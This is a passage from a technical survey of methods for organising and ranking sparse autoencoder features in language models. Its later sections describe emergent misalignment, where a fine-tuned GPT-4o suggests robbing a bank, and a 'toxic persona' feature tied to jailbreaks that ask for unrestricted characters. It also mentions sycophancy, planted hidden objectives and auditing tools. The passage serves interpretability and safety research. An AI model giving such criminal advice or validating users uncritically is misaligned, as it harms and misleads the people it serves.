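$$S(p, c) = \min(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p)$$

The two genuine time features score well and the political one scores badly. Training a classifier for the child feature in each candidate pair takes more work than counting firings, so this method is more practical for checking a group than for searching a dictionary of millions of features.

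Researchers can also ignore the features and cluster the text of their labels. NeuronScope does this on a small scale when it merges similar conditions for a single neuron. Clustering the labels of a whole dictionary would bring together features in distant layers, or even different models, whose directions aren't comparable. But the clusters depend entirely on the labels, so a feature with a misleading label would end up in the wrong one. The feature for war as a figure of speech, for example, would be grouped with the business features because its example texts suggest business competition. I would be inclined to trust such a cluster only if its members also fired together or had similar effects.

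A fourth method trains another SAE, which Leask and colleagues call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions. Theirs describes each of the 49,152 features in a GPT-2 dictionary as a mixture of about four "meta-features" from a set of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein breaks down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

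A person could read the 2,304 meta-features in 38 hours at a minute each, compared with 820 hours for the full dictionary. But the summary loses a lot, explaining only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Given the labels of a feature's meta-features, GPT-4o-mini picked that feature's label out of five options 73% of the time. The meta-features also closely resemble the features of an ordinary small dictionary, so training one would provide much of the same overview. At the same ratio, there would still be 1.6 million meta-features for the 34 million features of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which would take about 13 years to read.

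Researchers also group small sets of features by hand, for example when they simplify attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another on a single prompt.

### Dictionaries trained to have levels

Bussmann and colleagues change the training so that broad features survive. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, divides one dictionary into nested parts. For Gemma 2 2B, the parts contain the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536 features. Each part must rebuild the activation without help from later features:

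$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}^{(m)} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha L_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

Here *M* is the set of sizes, *x̂*<sup>(*m*)</sup> is the reconstruction from the first *m* features, and *L*<sub>aux</sub> is the usual extra term for reviving dead features.

In the Lily example, suppose the female feature is in the first part and the Lily feature comes later. If the female feature fires, the first reconstruction misses only *c*, for a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the first reconstruction misses both *p* and *c*, for an error of 2. Absorption now adds 1 to the error and reduces total strength by only 0.59, so it no longer lowers the loss unless the penalty on strength is large. The Gemma dictionaries limit the number of active features instead of penalising their strength, but the trade-off is similar.

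This ordering tells a reader which features to read first, but not which narrow features belong to which broad one. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build in that link by giving every top-level feature a small SAE of its own:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in K} \bigl( z_j d_j + U_j\, \mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j x) \bigr)$$

*K* is the set of the 32 strongest top-level features, with strengths *z<sub>j</sub>* and directions *d<sub>j</sub>*. *V<sub>j</sub>* compresses the activation to four or eight numbers, and *U<sub>j</sub>* converts the small SAE's output back to full size. Each small SAE has 16 or 64 sub-features, only one of which can fire at a time. The loss is the squared error of the full reconstruction plus 0.1 times the error of the top level alone, with small penalties for overlapping features and total strength.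 One top-level feature responds to marriage, and its sub-features include ones for divorce and engagement.

Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE allows more levels. A feature can fire only if its parent does:

$$f_i^*(x) = f_i(x)\, \mathbf{1}[f_{\mathrm{parent}(i)}^*(x) > 0]$$

The last factor is 1 if the parent fires and 0 otherwise. As in the Matryoshka design, each level must rebuild the activation together with the levels above it, so the loss sums one squared error per level. During training, the method periodically moves dead features to parents with a lot of error left to explain. In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) similarly learn a series of SAEs together with the parent-child links between them.

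| Design | Reconstruction | Readability | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka, Bussmann and colleagues | 70% of variance explained, against 72% for a standard SAE | Absorption rate of 0.05, against 0.49; similar label scores | About 50% more training time |
| Two levels, Muchane and colleagues | Better than a standard SAE with as many top-level features | Less absorption; fewer duplicates across languages | Some features remain hard to interpret |
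| Tree, Cao and colleagues | Better than standard and Matryoshka SAEs | Label scores similar to Matryoshka's | More dead features; some wrong links |

The absorption rates come from a test on first letters, where a feature for words that begin with L should fire on all of them. The Matryoshka SAE explains two points less variance, but that loss is worthwhile for a reader because its broad features mostly mean what their labels suggest. The two-level design's better reconstruction is less surprising, because every top-level feature comes with at least 16 extra ones. Its gain across languages is modest. Muchane and colleagues compared the eight strongest features at the end of the same sentence in English and French, and their figures work out to an average of 3.8 shared features, compared with 3.1 for a standard SAE.

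None of this guarantees that the features are the ones the model uses. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) generated artificial data from 256 known features, some of which fired only when a parent feature did. All 200 standard SAEs rebuilt the data almost perfectly, but even in the best setting, only 3.6% of the true features had a close match. Plascencia didn't test the hierarchical designs, so they may do better, but a hierarchy built on features like these would have little real structure to organise. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that Matryoshka training doesn't ensure that the same useful features return in another run.

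### Finding one feature among 33 million

In the best case, a tree would make even the largest dictionary easy to search. If every branch divides into 32 at each of five levels, the tree has 32<sup>5</sup>, or 33.5 million, leaves. A reader who compares 32 labels at each level and follows the best one reads at most 160 labels to reach any leaf. At a minute per label, that takes under three hours, compared with 280 years for the whole list.

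A single wrong choice makes the search fail. If each of the five choices is right with probability *q*, independently of the others, the search succeeds with probability *q*<sup>5</sup>.

| Choices that are right | Searches that arrive |
|---|---|
| 73% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% |

The first row uses the 73% from the meta-SAE test. That test offered five options instead of 32 and involved identifying a feature from its groups, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that 90% may be optimistic. Absorption would cause further errors. For example, a search for "Lily" under "female words" would fail if the name were elsewhere in the tree.

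A careful reader could follow the two best branches at every level. This means reading up to 992 labels, which would take about 17 hours. If the right branch is among those two 99% of the time at each level, the reader will find the right feature in 95% of searches.

No existing dictionary has this shape. Muchane and colleagues' largest examples have about 16,000 top-level features with 16 sub-features each, so scanning the top level would take a reader some 270 hours. Cao and colleagues' trees have up to four levels but at most about 49,000 features. A tree also helps mainly with finding something the reader already has in mind, since someone looking for unexpected behaviour wouldn't know which branch to follow.

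### Concepts that don't fit a tree

There is some evidence that models store categories hierarchically. Muchane and colleagues based their design on earlier findings that a model represents "corgi" as the direction for "dog" plus a second part that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The breed-specific parts lie in a small subspace that belongs to "dog".

Other concepts have several parents. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe all nine combinations with six features, using two at a time. A larger one can have a feature for each combination, such as "blue square", and use one at a time. "Blue square" belongs equally under "blue" and "square", as Einstein belongs under both scientists and Germany. In a tree, the feature must go under one parent or be listed twice, but a network of overlapping groups can keep both links.

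Curved concepts are a more serious problem. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-2 in which a cluster of features together traces a loop for the days of the week. In an idealised version, the seven days sit at equal steps around a circle:

$$v_k = \left( \cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7} \right), \quad k = 0, \ldots, 6$$

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, Monday has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with Tuesday and Sunday, but −0.90 with Thursday and Friday. A neighbour list for Monday would leave out most of the week, and a tree that divided the days by similarity would have to separate two adjacent days. A group called "days of the week" would be correct, but the reader would also need to see the order of the days, which no single feature shows. Researchers call curves and surfaces like this circle manifolds.

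*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) cites signs that models contain hierarchical, nonlinear and multi-dimensional features, though it is unclear how common they are. It proposes an SAE that picks features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. In Cao and colleagues' tests, this design had the best reconstruction of the four compared, but its features were the hardest to interpret and had the most absorption and splitting. Allowing more complicated structure therefore doesn't necessarily make a dictionary easier to read.

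### An atlas organised for readers

Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026), in *TRAIL-UKB*, organised much smaller dictionaries without arranging them in a tree. Their model predicts missing diagnoses in the medical histories of 502,383 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The two dictionaries, one for each layer, together have 7,712 live features. Reading them all would take about 130 hours, which makes this one of the few atlases that one person could read in full.

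Every feature has a card that lists the diagnoses that activate it, their timing, other illnesses, genetic associations and effects on the model's predictions. The card also gives a simple rule for when the feature fires and a short description written by a language model. These are some of the entries for a feature about acid reflux.

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of its total strength that falls on reflux diagnoses | 98.6% |
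| Share of reflux diagnoses on which it fires | 31.0% |
| Share of its strength in patients who also have gastritis or duodenitis | 99.6% |
| The share expected from its diagnoses alone | 31.2% |
| Rule | The diagnosis is reflux and the patient has gastritis or duodenitis |

The expected share is the most useful idea here for other dashboards. Many reflux patients have gastritis anyway, so any reflux feature would seem related to it. Antal and colleagues therefore take the usual context of each diagnosis *t*, *B<sub>t</sub>*, and weight it by the share of the feature's strength that falls on that diagnosis, π<sub>*t*</sub>:

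$$Q = \sum_t \pi_t B_t$$

The gap between 99.6% and 31.2% shows that the feature responds to more than reflux. The researchers checked this by editing records. Adding an earlier gastritis diagnosis made the feature fire in 98.4% of 128 records where it had not fired before. They could remove such a diagnosis from only 42 of another 128 records, and the reported rates imply that the feature stopped firing in 41 of those 42.

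The rules also sort the features into families. Of the 7,167 features with enough data, 2,037 mainly detect particular diagnoses, and their rules predict new firings almost perfectly, so a reader can skim most of them. Rules that depend on the order of a patient's illnesses work much less well, with a median score of 0.32, where 1 is perfect, so those features need closer reading. The language model's confidence ratings also help show which features need closer reading. It wrote its descriptions without access to the rules, yet the median rule score rose from 0.56 for features it rated plausible but uncertain to 1.00 for those it rated highly specific and well supported.

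One card revealed a feature that fires mostly on self-reported illnesses dated 1 July, apparently a placeholder for unknown dates. Moving those events to 15 June switched the feature off. Without the card, someone might have mistaken the feature for a seasonal pattern in disease.

A language model's features would be harder to organise this way. The medical model has a vocabulary of only 1,133 tokens, nearly all of them diagnoses with known meanings, and its records include dates and ages that can be used to build rules. Ordinary text has no ready-made list of conditions. Antal and colleagues also haven't tested whether the cards help clinicians more than simpler summaries would.

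## Which features should a person look at first?

Few dictionaries are as small as the UK Biobank atlas, so most researchers don't try to read every feature. They use triage instead. A computed rule ranks the features, and a person or a language-model agent examines only the top of the list. The rule largely determines what they find, because nobody is likely to look at a feature ranked 5,000th out of two million. Most current work uses one or more of six rules.

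| Rule | Question | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Which features fire most strongly on this text? | One text |
| Ablation or attribution | Which features made this answer more likely? | A text and an answer |
| Text difference | Which features fire more in one set of texts than in another? | Two sets of texts |
| Model difference | Which features changed between these models? | Two related models |
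| Label search | Which labels resemble this phrase? | Labels and a query |
| Label judgement | Which labels look relevant to safety? | Labels and a language model |

### Strength and effect on one prompt

The simplest rule sorts features by their highest strength on any token of a text, where *x<sub>t</sub>* is the activation at token *t*:

$$s_i = \max_t f_i(x_t)$$

A person can look first at the features that activate most strongly, which takes one run of the model. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests methods for finding hidden behaviour in language models, gives its auditing agent a tool that runs the model on 50 prompts and keeps the 50 strongest features at each token. Some of these only track syntax, so the tool needs further filters. Ranking by strength can also include features that had no influence on the answer and miss weak ones that had a lot.

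Ablation measures that influence. If *L* is the model's loss on a given answer (the negative logarithm of the answer's probability), the effect of feature *i* is

$$I_i = L(f_i \leftarrow 0) - L$$

A positive value means that the answer becomes less likely without the feature. Each feature needs its own run, so ranking two million features on one answer would take two million runs. Attribution estimates all the effects at once from the gradient *g<sub>t</sub>*, which gives the change in loss for a tiny change in the activation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use this version:

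$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\bigl((x_t - \bar{x}) \cdot d_i\bigr)$$

Here *x̄* is the average activation over many prompts. If moving the activation one unit along *d<sub>i</sub>* would lower the loss by 0.5, and the activation is already two units further along *d<sub>i</sub>* than average, the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The formula leaves out the SAE's encoder for simplicity, so a direction can have a high attribution on a token where its feature doesn't fire.

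Dupre la Tour and Mossing of OpenAI applied this to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general. Their model had learned to give false health information. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt, and ranked features by the difference in attribution between the two. They then steered with each of the top 100 features, and with each of the 100 features whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and a normal one. More of the features chosen by attribution could push a model towards or away from misaligned answers. They found the same for a model that validated users' beliefs too readily.

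Many researchers rank features by how closely their strength correlates with a behaviour, which doesn't require computing a gradient. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such data generally can't determine what an intervention will do. Ordinary prompts move the activation in only some directions, and an intervention may move it in another, where the data contain no information about the model's response. In experiments on four models, attribution correctly predicted whether deleting a feature would make an answer more or less likely in 91–97% of cases, while a linear fit to the feature's strength did so in only 17–35%. The comparison puts the linear fit at some disadvantage, because the fit used only the last token of the prompt and therefore often predicted no change for features that fire earlier, which Guo and colleagues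 counted as wrong.

Attribution is reliable only for moderate changes. When Guo and colleagues steered features at five times their highest observed strength, the real effect differed from the estimate by more than half for most features. Checking whether several attribution methods agree isn't a good substitute for an intervention, because *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that agreement between methods didn't predict agreement with causal effects. Ablation and attribution can also both miss a feature that has a backup, since deleting it alone changes little.

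### Comparing two sets of texts or two models

A researcher who has no particular answer in mind can compare two collections of text, A and B. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, count the documents in which each feature fires, *n<sub>i</sub>*, and divide by the total number of documents, *N*:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{n_i^A}{N^A} - \frac{n_i^B}{N^B}$$

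The texts can come from any source. Jiang and colleagues run them all through one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and use its features to compare the writing of other models.

Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *LatentDiff*, compare the full distributions of strength in two sets of images, *P<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup>* and *P<sub>i</sub><sup>B</sup>*. Their score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

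$$J_i = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i^A \,\Vert\, M_i) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i^B \,\Vert\, M_i), \qquad M_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_i^A + P_i^B)$$

This also detects a feature that fires equally often in both sets but more strongly in one. The score has no sign, so they use the difference in average strength to tell which set has more of the feature.

Rare behaviour can rank low on either score and be missed. A feature that fires in one of 10,000 documents and never in the other set has a frequency difference of 0.0001, so it could rank below thousands of small differences in style. A difference won't appear at all if the dictionary has no feature for it. Flora and colleagues therefore add a second method that finds the most distinctive images without using features, then uses a language model to describe them.

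The comparison between models uses the same texts for both and takes the average change in strength:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\bar{f}_i^{\,\mathrm{new}}(x) - \bar{f}_i^{\,\mathrm{old}}(x)\bigr]$$

The bar is an average over the tokens of text *x*. Researchers seem to need to know what has gone wrong before they can choose texts that reveal it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the features most relevant to misalignment also ranked highly when the researchers used only examples from the fine-tuning data, which partly avoids this problem. With a crosscoder, a dictionary that covers two models at once, researchers don't need this comparison of strengths. A crosscoder gives each feature one decoder direction per model, and researchers typically rank features by the relative lengths of the two directions, according to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*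 (2026).

Researchers who sort only by the largest increases would miss features that became weaker. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes several features, among the 1,000 with the largest decreases, that could make misaligned models behave well again when strengthened. Comparing two models also can't reveal a problem they share. Many of the features that change are unrelated to the behaviour of interest, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect this problem to be worse after broad training than after narrow training.

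### Searching and judging the labels

Label search turns the query *q* and each label *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* into vectors with a text-embedding model *e* and ranks features by cosine similarity:

$$s_i = \cos\bigl(e(q),\, e(\ell_i)\bigr)$$

Searching the labels is fast and needs no access to the model, but a relevant feature with a wrong label won't appear. For example, the same feature ranked first by attribution in both of Dupre la Tour and Mossing's experiments. GPT-5 read the texts that activated it most strongly and described them as long-form political argumentation about policy, governance and ideological conflict. A search for "misalignment" or "harmful advice" would probably rank that description low. But steering with the feature made answers provocative and aggressive, and increased misalignment by 53%, more than any other feature they tested.

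Some features may have no label. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features in the Llama dictionary they used. They suggest the gap may exist because Goodfire, the dictionary's developer, removed many harmful features, the ones a safety researcher would most want to find.

The last rule gives the labels to a language model with instructions *c* and ranks features by how likely the model thinks each is to matter:

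$$r_i = p(\text{relevant} \mid \ell_i, c)$$

In practice, tools often just keep or discard each feature. *AuditBench* uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to discard features whose labels are low-level or syntactic. The same model then scores how coherent the remaining features at each token are as a group, and the tool drops tokens that score below 0.4. A language model can recognise relevant labels that share no words with a query, but wrong labels can still mislead it. The coherence filter may also remove a feature that appears alone in an unexpected place, which an auditor might particularly want to see.

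Ranking by label score has all of these problems, and the rankings change greatly when a new sample of texts is drawn. A useful minimum test for any ranking rule is whether its top features do better than random ones. For example, *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which looks for features that influence robots' behaviour, compares three rankings with a random selection of live features.

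### A funnel from two million features to twenty

Reliable tests take too much work to run on every feature, so researchers usually narrow the list first with quick but unreliable rules. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) give an unusually complete account of this process in *BLOCK-EM*. They used a dictionary of about 131,000 features to compare Llama 3.1 8B with a version that had become misaligned after training on bad financial advice.

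1. They ran 44 prompts through both models and kept the 250 features whose strength rose most and the 250 whose strength fell most.
2. They steered with each of these 500 features at a fixed strength, once to make the normal model misaligned and once to repair the misaligned one. They kept the best 40 from each group.
3. They tried up to 15 strengths in each direction for the remaining 80, and compared the features at the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They kept 20.

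With one answer per prompt, the second step takes 500 × 2 × 44 = 44,000 answers, and the third takes 80 × 2 × 15 × 44, or about 106,000. Running the third step on the whole dictionary would take 173 million.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu don't know how many relevant features they lost, because nobody has tested the other 130,500. This table uses invented miss rates to show how losses add up in a hypothetical dictionary of two million features, 20 of which matter for some behaviour.

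| Step | Features kept | Relevant features missed at this step | Relevant features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dictionary | 2,000,000 | | 20 |
| Fires on the chosen prompts | 100,000 | 5% | 19 |
| Largest attribution differences | 1,000 | 30% | 13.3 |
| Label judged relevant | 200 | 25% | 10.0 |
| Steering changes the behaviour | 50 | 15% | 8.5 |
| Person reads the dashboard | 20 | 10% | 7.6 |

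Together, the steps lose more than 60% of the relevant features, though no single step's loss looks alarming. The 25% figure for labels is a guess based on how often Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the usual label didn't describe what a feature does to the output.

Skipping the label step would leave about 10 relevant features at the end instead of 7.6, but would require steering with 1,000 features instead of 200. Alternatively, the second step could take the top 1,000 features from each of two different rules. If each rule independently misses 30% of the relevant features, together they miss only 9%, and about 9.9 remain at the end. The actual gain would be smaller, because two rules that use the same dictionary and prompts will tend to miss the same features.

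A researcher can estimate how often a method misses patterns by planting known ones in the data. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with artificial patterns, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary documents. Ranking pairs of features by how often they occur together recovered the patterns. When a language model read the same documents, their order affected whether it found the patterns.

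### A thousand false alarms

Large dictionaries also produce false discoveries. Suppose a researcher tests a million features for a correlation with deceptive answers, and none is truly correlated. Each still has a one in 1,000 chance of a p-value below 0.001, so about 1,000 features will pass the test at that threshold. A language model could then write plausible labels for many of them.

If 100 features really are related to deception and the test detects 90, the list will contain about 1,090 features, of which only 8% are real. The standard corrections use a stricter threshold. Bonferroni divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests *m*. For a 5% chance of even one false alarm in a million tests, the p-value must be below 0.00000005. Benjamini–Hochberg instead limits the expected share of false alarms in the final list to a chosen level *q*. It sorts the p-values from smallest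 to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{m}$$

It then keeps the first *k* features. The other common safeguard is to use held-out data, where the researcher picks features on one set of texts and tests them again on a new one. The table compares these methods for a million features, assuming that the 100 real ones all have equally strong effects and that the test statistics follow a normal distribution.

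| Procedure | Real features found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.001, no correction | 90 | 1,000 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 19 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | 52 | 6 |
| p below 0.001, then again on new data of the same size | 81 | 1 |

The last row does best partly because it uses twice as much data, but new texts are often easy to obtain. The corrections and the second test assume the observations are independent, which tokens from the same document are not, so the researcher should count documents instead of tokens.

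Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a different method, called knockoffs, which allows for correlations between features. It gives every feature an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the outcome. A classifier then learns from the features and copies together, and the method compares the size of their weights:

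$$W_i = |\beta_i| - |\tilde{\beta}_i|$$

For a feature with no real link to the outcome, *W<sub>i</sub>* is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of strongly negative values gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones belong to such features. Enkhbayar tested 512 features of a small model for a link to whether a film review was positive or negative, and selected 129 at a false discovery rate of 10%.

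A feature can fail the test for lack of data, so Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that the other 75% don't carry information relevant to the task. The method required more texts than features, so Enkhbayar first reduced the dictionary from 32,768 features to the 512 with the highest average strength. This step could easily remove rare features. The copies came from a bell-curve model of feature strengths, which fits poorly when most strengths are zero.

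Held-out data matters even when researchers use no p-values, because the top features in any selection score well partly by chance. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained a model with a penalty for moving their 20 features in the misaligned direction. The penalty reduced misalignment both on the 44 prompts they had used to select the features and on 29 new prompts, but at high settings the reduction was larger on the selection prompts. A feature that passes all these checks may still only correlate with the behaviour, so researchers need to intervene on it to test whether it is a cause.

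### When ablation picks accidents of training

Ranking by ablation measures an effect directly, which seems to avoid that problem, but in many models the top of the ranking depends on the random seed used to train the SAE. Delisle and Tan showed this in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026). They trained several SAEs on the same data and counted a feature as shared if another run contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In five of the ten models they tested, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

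The cause is a few huge values that language models produce on certain tokens. Because of these values, 70–99.9% of the variance in the activations that Delisle and Tan studied lies along one direction. An SAE has to rebuild the component along this direction but can do so in many ways. Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the component to rebuild is (12, 0).

- One feature with the direction (1, 0) can do it with a strength of 12.
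- Two features with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can do it with a strength of 10 each, because their second numbers cancel.

The reconstruction is equally good in both cases, and TopK training doesn't penalise the higher total strength, so the solution depends on the starting point. Deleting the first of the two tilted features changes the result from (12, 0) to (6, −8). The −8 is an error in a direction unrelated to the component, and it can badly disrupt the model, which makes the feature look very important. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature outside the dominant direction caused 88–100% of the damage, which supports this explanation.

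Only about 1% of features are of this kind, and over the whole dictionary, importance and reproducibility are weakly but positively related. But these features collect at the top of the list, where people doing triage look. The two Gemma 2 models did not have this problem, with 87% and 92% of their top 50 features shared. The dominant direction accounts for less of the variance in those models.

The main remedy is to subtract the dominant component from the activations, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the output. This raised the shared portion of the top 50 features in the affected models from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. A simpler remedy, which works on an existing dictionary, is to exclude from the ranking every feature whose decoder direction has a squared cosine similarity of 0.01 or more with the dominant direction. This removes at most 4% of live features and raises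 the shared portion to 77.5–96%.

The corrected lists are more reproducible, but not always much more useful. Delisle and Tan chose five features from each top 50 and tried to use them to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". With the simpler remedy, success rose from 0% to 32% in one Pythia model but only to 9% in GPT-2 and 4% in Qwen. Attribution approximates ablation, so it may have the same weakness. An easy precaution is to check how closely the top features align with the dominant direction before reading their dashboards.

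### Choosing features to label in a protein model

If features that arise by chance in one training run don't recur in another, researchers could use a second run to choose which features to label. Jedryszek and Crook tried this in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (August 2026). Boltz-1 is an open model that predicts the shapes of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. The amino acids play roughly the role of tokens here. The researchers measured each feature's stability as its average similarity to its closest counterparts in two other training runs.

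Researchers tested 141 rarely firing features with an intruder task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw five stretches of protein, four on which a feature fires and one on which it doesn't, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and a feature passed if the model was right at least half the time. Only 17 passed. The researchers compared two ways of choosing which features to test.

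| Features tested | Number tested | Number that pass | Tests per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 141 | 17 | 8.3 |
| Stability of at least 0.5 | 17 | 9 | 1.9 |
| At least half of firings on one amino acid | 25 | 14 | 1.8 |

Choosing features by stability reduced the number of tests per success by a factor of 4.4, but it missed nearly half of the features that would have passed. The simpler rule, which checks whether a feature mostly fires on a single amino acid, found more of them and needed no extra training runs. It may work so well because it selects features that suit the judge, Claude. A program that looked only at which amino acids the feature had highlighted did slightly better than Claude on the intruder task (36% correct compared with 34%), so Claude was probably doing much the same thing.

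The stability filter also rejected some of the most interesting features. Five of the 17 passing features respond to places where a protein does a particular job, such as holding a zinc atom. The stability filter kept one of these five, and the amino-acid rule kept four. One of the rejected features fires on a histidine, an amino acid, within a three-part pattern found in enzymes called kinases. In proteins with this pattern, it fired on no other histidine.

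The result is preliminary because Jedryszek and Crook chose this group of rare features after an earlier sample had shown no benefit from stability, and thought of the amino-acid rule after looking at the same 141 features. They disclose both facts and call for tests on new samples. Even so, the missed features are a good reason to use stability to decide which features to read first, and not to exclude any permanently.

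### Known and unknown concepts

Label search requires knowing what to look for, while comparing texts or models can turn up things nobody had thought of. Peng and colleagues argue in their position paper that SAEs are much better suited to the second kind of task. They point out that the best-known negative results all involve concepts researchers had named in advance. On 113 classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly. In a test with 500 concepts, asking a model to include a concept worked better than steering with an SAE feature.

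Peng and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, so a classifier for a known concept gains nothing from using it. When the concept is unknown, researchers can't train a classifier for it, so a long list of precise candidates is valuable. Second, a feature that fires unreliably directly weakens a detector, but in discovery it only wastes a test. If a feature leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests attract more readers, the researcher can mark which headlines mention protests and test the idea without the feature.

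The data-comparison results support this in part. Jiang and colleagues compared different models' answers to the same prompts. They ranked features by difference in frequency, relabelled the top 200 and had a language model turn them into at most ten hypotheses. A judge then checked every answer for each hypothesized property. For example, Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities in a question 20 percentage points more often than other leading models. On average, the SAE hypotheses described larger differences than those from a language model that read the answers directly, which cost two to eight times as much.

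Flora and colleagues report a similar advantage for images. They built pairs of photo collections that differ in only a small share of pictures, which might show dogs with surfboards in one collection and dogs with motorcycles in the other. Descriptions from the SAE ranking had an average similarity of 0.55 to the correct answer, compared with 0.30 for a method that uses captions.

But *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) improved the direct method and found that it performed about as well as the SAE and usually described more abstract differences. Jiang and colleagues also noticed that SAE hypotheses are more fine-grained, such as "asking clarifying question", where a language model might report "flawed reasoning". The clearest advantages of an SAE are therefore lower cost, since the same features can serve many comparisons, and finer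 detail.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts the more important problem. Much safety work starts with a known concept, such as deception or sabotage. In that case, training a classifier on the model's activations is probably a better first step than searching millions of labels for the word "deception". A feature ranking is more useful when the researcher wants to know what else is different about the model.

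## What has this found in real investigations?

Researchers have used feature rankings to investigate several large models. In four of the best-documented cases, all from 2025, they changed the model's behaviour by intervening on the features they found. It is less clear whether they needed a dictionary of millions of features to get these results.

| Model studied | Features in the dictionary | How researchers chose features | Features studied closely |
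|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trained on bad advice | 2.1 million | Largest rise in strength, then steering | 10 |
| A model with a planted objective | 10 million | By hand, already knowing the objective | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 1 million | Mostly by rise in strength or by hand | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | Influence on one answer | Often hundreds per prompt |

### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

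OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* looked for the features behind emergent misalignment. In one example, GPT-4o learned to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

The researchers trained their dictionary on the middle layer of GPT-4o before chat training because they expected the relevant concepts to have formed by then. They narrowed down the dictionary's features in three steps, much as Ustaomeroglu and Qu later did for Llama 3.1 8B.

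1. They ran 44 test prompts through the original model and nine misaligned versions, ranked the features by their average rise in strength, and kept the top 1,000.
2. They steered the original model with each of these at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
3. They tuned the strength for each of the 40 and kept ten.

They interpreted the features only after that, using example texts, labels from OpenAI's o3 model and lists of raised tokens. The table shows the ten features' positions in the first ranking and in a second one that used 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the test prompts.

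| Feature | Rank on test prompts | Rank on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | not in top 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | not in top 1,000 |

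Someone who read only the top 100 features in either ranking would have found four of the ten, including the one with the strongest effect. At a minute per feature, that takes under two hours. Searching the labels would have been much less effective, because few people looking for the cause of malicious behaviour would open a feature labelled as miscellaneous fiction.

The toxic persona feature fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, especially those that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers think that GPT-4o learned such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on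 bad advice strengthened them because they make bad advice more likely, which also brought out the rest of their behaviour. In support of this, steering with the feature improved the original model's predictions on all the bad-advice datasets and worsened them on almost all the good-advice ones.

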